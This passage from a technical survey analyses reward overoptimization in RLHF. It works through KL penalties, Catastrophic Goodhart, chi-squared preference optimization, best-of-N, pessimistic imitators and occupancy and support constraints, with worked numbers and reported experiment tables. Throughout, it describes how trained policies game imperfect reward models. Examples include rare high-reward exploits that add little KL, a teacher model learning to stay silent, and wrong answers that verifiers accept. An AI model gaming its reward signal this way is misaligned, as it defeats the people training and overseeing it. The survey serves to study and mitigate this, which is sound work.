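An exploit also adds little KL if it changes only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without ground-truth labels, where a response earns reward if its final answer matches the majority of the policy's own samples. The policy can score well by always giving the same answer, and the paper argues that a token-by-token KL penalty favours changing only the answer and leaving the reasoning alone. If the reference policy gives some answer with 5% probability after any line of reasoning, always giving that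 answer adds about 3 nats of KL, whereas changing 500 tokens of reasoning at 0.1 nats each would add 50.

*ARMOR* (2026) also notes that the KL penalty applies to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not to good responses that the policy has stopped giving. A policy can therefore incur little penalty while narrowing to a few shortcuts that the reference already uses.

As with the stock phrase, the exploits are easier to see in individual log ratios than in the average KL. In the first example, each exploit has a log ratio of 10.8 and every other response has about −0.05, so a team that reads the responses with the largest log ratios would find the exploit quickly.

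### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

The 20-point exploit has a fixed payoff, but if the proxy's errors are unbounded and heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

Their proof constructs such a policy. Suppose the proxy reward averages zero under the reference policy, and let F(t) be the probability that it exceeds a high threshold *t*. For a chosen gain *c*, the new policy multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, so that together they make up a share *c*/*t* of its output. It scales down the probability of all other responses by another common factor.

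1. Responses above the threshold score more than *t* on average, so this share raises the mean reward by about *c* or more.
2. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/F(t)).
3. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any small number *a*, F(t) is therefore larger than exp(−at) once *t* is high enough. The logarithm is then less than *at*, and the KL divergence is less than *ac*.

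Since *a* can be as small as we like, the KL divergence approaches zero while the gain stays at *c* or more. The proof works for every *c*, so the gain has no upper bound.

The table applies this construction with *c* = 10 to a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding *t* is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is exp(−t).

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
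|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the same 10-point gain requires less KL divergence as the exploits become rarer and more extreme. The required KL divergence barely changes with the light tail, because a response that scores ten times higher is so much rarer.

The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. A policy can reproduce any distribution over responses by giving each token the probability it has under that distribution, given the preceding tokens.

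A second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed, the amount a policy can raise it approaches zero as the KL divergence does. Policies with a small KL divergence can therefore reach an enormous proxy reward with a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Neither theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the result, points out that if the true reward is heavy-tailed too, a small KL divergence doesn't restrict its average either.

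The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both KL and proxy reward grow, possibly along with the true reward. They worry more about a KL cap, which limits how often the policy uses exploits but not how extreme they are. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so quality may fall back to its starting level. They argue this informally, without a proof.

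They did produce the pattern in one training run. They took a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B with PPO, adjusting the penalty to hold KL near 0.5. Midway through, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the policy filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

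A commenter on the forum post objected that rewards extreme enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as outliers during training. The poster accepted the criticism but said future training methods might use rewards that people can't inspect so easily. For current methods the objection seems right, and an alarm on the largest rewards in each batch adds almost no overhead.

### Why independence matters

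If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the optimal policy's true reward instead grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided the true reward has no maximum.

The printed proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* appears to assume this conclusion in its last step, but the closed-form optimum gives a direct argument for errors with thin enough tails, such as normal ones. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by

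exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

If V and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor shifts the errors but does not change the distribution of V. The true reward is therefore distributed exactly as if the policy had optimized V alone with the same β, and lowering β moves the policy to higher values of V.

For normal distributions, the true reward and the error each shift by their variance divided by β. With a true-reward variance of 1, an error variance of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the true reward rises by 2 and the error by 1. This matches the earlier noise-only calculation, where a proxy gain of 3 gave a gold gain of 2. The increase in true reward accounts for 2 of the 3 nats of KL, and the increase in error accounts for the other 1.

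The argument fails without independence, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the paper, V has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a variance of 4. Very high scores nearly always belong to responses in this middle range with large positive errors. By direct calculation, the average true reward can't exceed 1, no matter how strong the selection is (the paper puts the limit at 0). If the errors were independent, the theorem would allow unlimited gains.

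Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain the falling gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. They suggest that high-error responses may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable in themselves. They also allow that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' study might have had heavy-tailed errors.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

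The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because one plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while another test was consistent with a light one. The Llama texts are more informative because they resemble a reference policy's output.

Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best input it found scored about 2.6 points above average, and Llama's log probability for it was about −1,340. Using that input for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. With the same KL, a policy could draw every response from the top one in 630,000 by reward, which would raise the average much more.

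These tests measured the reward rather than the error, and they covered two small models that are now old. The search tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light tail also doesn't protect against a fixed 20-point exploit, because the first example needs only one such response.

Little of the more recent work is directly comparable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. One set of its experiments makes the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, and another produces heavy tails with token-level attacks that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail for each prompt, but its rewards have a maximum, and it calls a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to that maximum.

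One way the first of these papers created a heavy tail was to raise the absolute value of each score to a power while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This preserves the ranking of every pair of responses, but with heavy-tailed rewards, the gold reward no longer rose steadily with the proxy reward during training with a KL penalty. Best-of-N would have chosen the same responses with or without the change because it uses only the ranking. A team using a KL penalty therefore has to check the scale of the scores as well as their order, and accuracy on pairs of responses does not measure scale.

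### Exploits that score the same as correct answers

An exploit can survive a KL penalty without an unusually high reward. When an exploit and another response have equal rewards, the exponential factor in the earlier formula for their probability ratio at the KL optimum is 1 for every β, so the ratio is the same as under the reference policy.

Suppose a verifier gives 1 point to accepted answers and 0 to rejected ones. The reference policy answers correctly 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and gives a rejected answer otherwise. The optimal policy has these percentages:

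| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 48 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 25 | 1 |
| Approaching 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

Correct answers remain three times as common as accepted wrong ones. Moving probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones would increase the KL divergence without increasing the proxy reward. Always answering correctly gives a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, compared with 0.92 for the 75–25 mixture, which earns the same proxy reward.

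A larger β makes all accepted answers rarer, including correct ones as well as exploits. Measuring KL in the other direction, from the reference policy to the new one, also leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded responses unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that with equal verifiable rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum under either direction tends to be a concentrated distribution.

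In this example the true reward never falls, since correct answers rise from 30% to 75%. But actual training can depart from the optimum, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports runs in which acceptance rose while correctness fell. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a policy towards a single outcome, a pressure that a KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

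Even at the optimum, a small difference in scores can greatly change the odds between two answers. If the wrong answer scores 0.2 points more than the correct one and β is 0.05, the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one increase 55-fold, from 1:3 to about 18:1.

The same reasoning applies to the factual assistant. If the reward model favors a confident tone but doesn't detect factual errors, confident wrong answers and confident correct ones score alike, and no setting of β will change their relative probabilities.

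### When the reference policy is a guess about people

So far the reference policy has served as a fixed standard of normal behaviour. For a language model, it usually descends from a network trained to predict human text, so it only approximates the people who wrote that text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can amplify the reference policy's uncertainty about what those people would do, and so reach behaviour they would avoid.

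The direction of the KL divergence is part of the reason. Training an imitator minimizes the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, which is large when the imitator gives low probability to something the demonstrator does. This divergence only slightly penalizes the imitator for giving a small probability to something the demonstrator never does. If the imitator gives a 0.1% chance to an action the demonstrator never takes, that adds only 0.001 nats. Yet, by the earlier calculation, a policy one nat away from the imitator can take the action 22% of the time, and the divergence from that policy to the demonstrator is infinite.

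More careful reasoning doesn't remove these small probabilities. In a new situation, the imitator hasn't seen what the demonstrator would do, so it can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues study this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. Each additional bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. Their main proof has four steps:

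1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to actions that nearly maximize the proxy reward.
2. The variant needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, a target value and a search procedure. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't change the ratio of their weights.
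4. When the event occurs, the imitator gives at least 2^−Δ of its probability to the reward-maximizing behaviour. A policy that adopts this behaviour therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ is 20, the limit is 13.9 nats in total, however long the policy continues. More demonstrations help very little, because as they accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly.

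No real system can run Solomonoff induction, so the researchers also tested a language model. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral 8x7B was both the student and the reference policy. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The researchers couldn't find a setting of the ordinary per-token KL penalty that both allowed learning and restrained a high-reward strategy, so they built a policy network that kept the total KL for each 256-token conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

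With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences accounted for most of the KL. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

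When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length without changing the total KL budget, the average KL per token fell. Empty messages remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low KL per token is therefore weak reassurance in long conversations, and they advise teams to monitor total KL.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can switch a language model into a simple pattern with a small, one-time increase in KL. The proof also needs reward-maximizing behaviour to be simple in general, and the experiment doesn't confirm this because the behaviour it tested, silence, is already simple. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its learned policy earned much less reward than the others.

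The paper doesn't conclude that other distance measures would do better. If a team limits total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even when the reference policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference policy. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. This resembles taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores, but uses action probabilities instead of rewards.

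Suppose three hypotheses assign probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 1% to an action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator takes the weighted average of these probabilities, which is a small positive number that reinforcement learning can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives the action zero probability, and any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator must do the same.

If the set contains the true demonstrator, the pessimistic probability of every action is no higher than the demonstrator's. A policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so any upper limit on the first also holds for the second. Limiting KL divergence from an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this.

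The lowest probabilities add up to less than one whenever the hypotheses disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help, so someone has to be available. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the chance of asking falls towards zero over time. The guarantee also requires a cautious enough threshold for dropping hypotheses, and a more cautious threshold keeps more hypotheses that can disagree.

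The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where failures could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. The method also gives up useful strategies that no demonstrator would have tried.

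Even a perfect pessimistic reference policy would protect only against behaviour that the demonstrators avoid. For the factual assistant, it could block strings that no person would write, but it would still allow confident wrong answers, because people sometimes write those.

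## Chi-squared penalties and support constraints

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes, so it charges little for rare exploits with high rewards. A chi-squared penalty depends on the ratio itself. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

where the sum covers all responses. Without the −1, this is the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's responses, known as the coverage coefficient C. It equals 1 when the policies match and grows as the new policy relies on responses that the reference seldom gives. Some papers halve the divergence, including Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, so a penalty weight of β in their notation corresponds to β/2 here.

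### The price of an exploit

Suppose a policy raises an exploit's probability from *q* to α and keeps the relative frequencies of all other responses. The divergence is then

χ² = (α − q)² / (q(1 − q))

Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 5% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500, compared with a KL divergence of 0.49 nats. Raising it from 1% to 5% gives a chi-squared divergence of only 0.16.

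If the exploit scores *G* points more than every other response, the policy that maximizes average reward minus βχ² gives it a share of

α = q + G q(1 − q)/(2β)

or 100% if the formula exceeds that. For a 20-point exploit and β = 0.1, the shares are:

| Reference probability | χ² at 5% of responses | χ² at 100% | Optimal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 999,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 999 | 10% |
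| 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 99 | 100% |

The values of β for KL and chi-squared penalties aren't directly comparable, but we can compare how much each must rise as the exploit becomes more common. Holding the 20-point exploit to 5% takes a KL β of 1.8 if the exploit starts at one in a million and 12 if it starts at 1%. The chi-squared β is 0.0002 and 2.5 in the same two cases. A light chi-squared penalty can therefore block very rare exploits while leaving the policy free to make many other changes, but common exploits need a much heavier one.

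With more than two kinds of response, the optimal ratio is

π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, (r(y) − ν)/(2β))

where ν makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows linearly with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the earlier example of the factual assistant's careful, overconfident and padded answers, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 leads to shares of 17%, 82% and 1.5%. The penalty keeps the padding rare, but the unearned confidence takes over. Two responses with equal rewards also keep their relative frequencies, as they do under KL.

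### How much reward error a policy can pick up

The main argument for chi-squared is that it limits how inaccurate the reward model can be on the new policy's responses. Let *e(y)* be the proxy's error on response *y*. Its average size under the new policy is

Σ π(y)|e(y)| = Σ [π(y)/√π_ref(y)] × [√π_ref(y) |e(y)|]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The first sum of squares is 1 + χ², and the second is the mean squared error under the reference policy, so

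average error under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error under π_ref)

The error reaches this limit in the stock phrase example. Suppose the phrase appears in one reference answer in a thousand, and the reward model adds 3 points to those answers but is otherwise exact. Its mean squared error is then 0.009. A policy that uses the phrase in every answer has a chi-squared divergence of 999, so the limit is √((1 + 999) × 0.009) = 3, which equals the actual error.

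An error that is the same on every response doesn't change how the optimizer ranks responses. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, therefore use a sharper bound, in which the gap between the proxy's gain over the reference policy and the true gain is at most the standard deviation of the error times √χ². No smaller bound holds for every error with that standard deviation.

KL gives a different limit. Treating the error as the reward in the KL-penalized objective shows that, for any β above zero,

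E_π[e] ≤ β KL + β log E_ref[exp(e/β)]

This limit is useful only if the exponential average is finite for some β. For normal errors with mean zero and variance *v*, the best choice of β gives a limit of √(2v KL). With a heavy upper tail, the exponential average is infinite at every β and there is no limit, which is why a policy could gain 10 points with almost no KL.

The chi-squared limit requires only a finite mean squared error. In the earlier example, where the probability of exceeding a threshold *t* was 1/t³, a 10-point gain took less KL as the threshold rose, but the chi-squared divergence of the same policies rises from about 10,000 at a threshold of 100 to 1,000,000 at a threshold of 10,000. If the tail shrinks more slowly than 1/t², however, the mean squared error is infinite and the chi-squared divergence needed for the gain falls towards zero, like the KL.

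A team also has to estimate the mean squared error. A sample of 500 reference answers has a 61% chance of containing no stock phrase, in which case the measured error would be zero.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It rearranges the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty to express the reward through the policy:

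r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Differences in this implied reward should predict people's choices. DPO therefore maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of

log σ(β log z₊ − β log z₋)

where z₊ and z₋ are the ratios π/π_ref for the preferred and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability.

In χ²-preference optimization (χPO), Huang and colleagues replace log *z* with *z* + log *z* and clip the resulting difference between the two responses. The new function corresponds to a penalty of KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. The KL term is necessary because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to zero, which makes it impossible to recover the implied reward from the policy. The theory allows any positive weight on the KL term.

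Suppose β = 0.1 and the data suggest that a response is 1 point better than one whose probability hasn't changed. DPO would then make the better response 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO would make it about 9 times as likely.

The method's guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy. A simplified version of the argument, with a separate reward model and a penalty of βχ², has three steps. Let ε be the standard deviation of the reward model's error under the reference policy. All gains are relative to that policy.

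1. Take any good policy, with divergence χ²_good. Its proxy gain is at least its true gain minus ε√χ²_good.
2. The trained policy maximizes proxy gain minus the penalty, so it does at least as well on this objective as the good policy.
3. The trained policy's proxy gain may exceed its true gain by ε√χ², but its penalty is βχ². Whatever its divergence, ε√χ² − βχ² is at most ε²/(4β).

The trained policy's true reward therefore falls short of the good policy's by at most

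ε√χ²_good + βχ²_good + ε²/(4β)

With ε = 0.1, χ²_good = 4 and β = 0.025, the shortfall is at most 0.4. This bound doesn't depend on the trained policy's divergence, so the data don't need to cover every policy training might produce. The third step fails with a KL penalty, because ε√χ² can be very large even when KL is small.

For χPO, the proof shows that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the good policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the network can represent the regularized optimum, that implied rewards are bounded, and that choices follow the logistic formula. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For a range of 5 points, it includes a factor of about 22,000, so the result shows how the data requirement scales but is of little use for calculating it. The best β depends on unknown quantities,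 and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. They also prove that coverage of one good policy isn't enough when preferences can be circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In one example from the χPO paper, a safe response with a true reward of 0.5 makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one with a true reward of 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons in the data. All other responses have a reward of 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their values. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.1 produces the bad rare response 60% of the time, and the average true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.26 to 0.20. With the χPO penalty, the bad response stays below 3% and the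 true reward rises to 0.47. A better-tuned KL penalty reaches about 0.42, but the paper shows that it approaches 0.5 far more slowly than χPO as *n* grows.

Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on TL;DR summarization, with Pythia 1B as the reference policy. The table shows each policy's win rate (%) against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
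|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard DPO setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better when training is longer or β is smaller. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularization, since χPO stays closer to the reference policy at the same β. The results show that χPO is much less sensitive to poor tuning, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

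### Applying the penalty to best-of-N

Best-of-N also changes the output distribution, and its chi-squared divergence grows much faster with N than its KL divergence. If no two responses tie, the chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. At N = 100, the chi-squared divergence is 49 and the KL divergence is 3.6 nats. At N = 10,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000 and the KL divergence is about 8.2 nats.

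Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any method can select responses to a single prompt using samples from the reference policy and an imperfect reward model. They prove that for every method and every attainable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a case in which the selected response falls short of a good policy's by at least

¼√(C × mean squared error)

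With C = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25 points, no matter how many samples the method draws.

With a well-chosen N, best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee if the good policy never makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. If only the average ratio is limited, which is all C measures, best-of-N's guarantee is weaker than the best possible one. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N's performance can fall once N passes a threshold.

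Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses rejection sampling to imitate a policy optimized with a chi-squared penalty. Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to the ratio of its likelihood under the target policy to its likelihood under the reference policy. For bounded rewards, the chi-squared optimum limits this ratio to about 1 + R/(2β), where R is the range of the rewards, so a finite number of samples gives a good approximation.

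Extra samples then bring the output closer to the same target policy, whereas in best-of-N they make the selection more extreme. The paper proves that inference-time pessimism can achieve the smallest possible shortfall, up to constants, and that its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as N grows. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell for several reference policies, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. The method still needs a suitable β. If β is too small, the target policy relies too much on the reward model.

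### Regularizing the states a policy visits

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can cause problems. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore regularizes the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

"Correlated Proxies" defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. This is narrower than overoptimization, because a policy whose true reward rises by 10 points and then falls by 8 is overoptimized but still better than the base policy.

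Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain in its standard deviations under that policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² compares the two occupancy measures. With *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but this formula doesn't guarantee any gain. The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximizes the right-hand side never does worse than the base policy, provided that *r* is known.

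Penalties on action probabilities can't give this guarantee. In one of the paper's constructions, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one, where it stays. If the chance is 1% and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the policy spends equal time in the two states. Doubling the chance to 2% adds only 0.004 nats of KL at each step in the good state, but reduces the share of time spent there to about one third. The paper proves that a failure of this kind exists for every divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, no matter how the penalty is scaled.

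The experiments used five environments:

- **Traffic:** a few autonomous cars influence a road network. The proxy is average speed and the true reward falls with total commute time. Unregularized cars block the on-ramps to keep the motorway moving.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy favours saving money on insulin over health.
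- **Language model:** the gold-reward design described earlier, with a smaller reward model as the proxy.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a grid, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

The table gives median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. The occupancy rows compare states and actions together.

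| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
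| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose environment, regularizing occupancy produced nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. In the tomato environment, regularizing occupancy and the choice of divergence both mattered. For the language model, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between seeds. In the pandemic environment, every penalized policy fell far short of a policy trained on the true reward, because a constraint doesn't add the political costs that the proxy omits.

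The researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a team wouldn't normally have. A version that compared only states gave mixed results. On the traffic task, its chi-squared score was −2.18, close to the base policy's.

An ordinary chatbot gives one response to a prompt and receives one score, so regularizing its responses also regularizes its occupancy. The two kinds of regularization can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation. The policy's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the log ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies, which the algorithm uses to adjust the reward.

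### Lowering the value of unsupported tokens

Chi-squared penalties still discourage some changes in regions where the reward model is accurate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a support constraint instead. They estimate which tokens could come next in the reward model's training responses, and call a token unsupported if its probability there is zero.

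The constraint acts on the value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each token. Ordinary training estimates a token's value from its immediate reward and the values of the tokens that may follow. The new method, behaviour-supported policy optimization, instead gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. At first, this also lowers the value of supported tokens that tend to lead to unsupported ones. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values match those from ordinary training. In theory, the policy keeps improving until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens, however far that is from the reference policy.

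Dai and colleagues tested the idea behind the method by comparing responses generated during training with responses from the initial model. The proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so the gap may partly reflect exploitation of the proxy, not just unfamiliarity.

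The implementation adds little computation because one network both scores responses and predicts their next tokens. But a language model gives every token a positive probability, so the team has to set a cutoff and treat tokens below it as unsupported. The cutoff applies to individual tokens, so a whole response can still be very unlikely. With a cutoff of 1%, a policy could choose ten tokens in a row that each have a probability just above 1%, and the sequence would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰.

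### What each constraint forbids

| Constraint | What it discourages | What it needs estimated | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² on responses | Making rare responses common | Response probabilities under both policies | Allows common exploits and overcharges for small changes throughout a long response |
| χ² on occupancy | Spending time in states the base policy rarely visits | Ratios of visit frequencies | Allows errors in familiar states and depends on the second network's accuracy |
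| Support constraint | Tokens absent from the reward data | Next-token probabilities and a cutoff | Allows supported exploits and unlikely combinations of supported tokens |

Chi-squared penalties are a problem for long responses because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent tokens, while KL adds. Suppose a harmless change in style gives each of 500 tokens a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. The total KL is about 2.5 nats, but the total chi-squared divergence is 144. Raising the frequency of an exploit from 0.1% to 38% of responses would produce the same chi-squared divergence.

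With a 3-point bonus and β = 0.1, a chi-squared penalty lets the stock phrase rise from 0.1% to only 1.6% of answers. But the support constraint may let it spread to every answer, because the phrase appears in the reward data. All three constraints allow the confident tone, which is common in both the reward data and the reference policy's answers.

The support constraint's effect on padding is harder to predict, because the network that predicts the next token may still assign a high probability to each additional word after an answer exceeds the usual length in the reward data.

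### A test with robot planners

Bakshi and Bose tested chi-squared weighting outside language modeling, on simulated robots that plan with a reward model learned from comparisons. At each step, the planner samples 256 action sequences around the plan of a policy cloned from demonstrations or logged data. It simulates each sequence, scores it with the reward model, averages the sequences with weights based on their scores, and takes the first action of the average. Weighting all sequences equally amounts to no search, and a lower temperature gives more weight to the highest-scoring ones.

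The usual weights grow exponentially with the score, as under a KL penalty, while chi-squared weights grow linearly above a threshold. The paper proves that if the team knows only the standard deviation σ of the scoring error across the proposed plans, chi-squared weights give the best guaranteed gain when temperature × √χ² = σ. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weighting can guarantee an improvement.

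To estimate σ, the researchers ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return and measured how often the reward model ranked them the same way. If the reward model agrees on a share *c* of the pairs, the estimated correlation is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), assuming normal distributions. The error σ is then √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. Agreement on 70% of pairs gives ρ = 0.59 and a σ equal to 81% of that standard deviation. If agreement is 50% or less, the planner doesn't search.

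The table gives average true return. "Cheetah" and "hopper" are walking robots, and the other tasks use a robot arm.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search, exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
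| Hard search, χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated χ² weights | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

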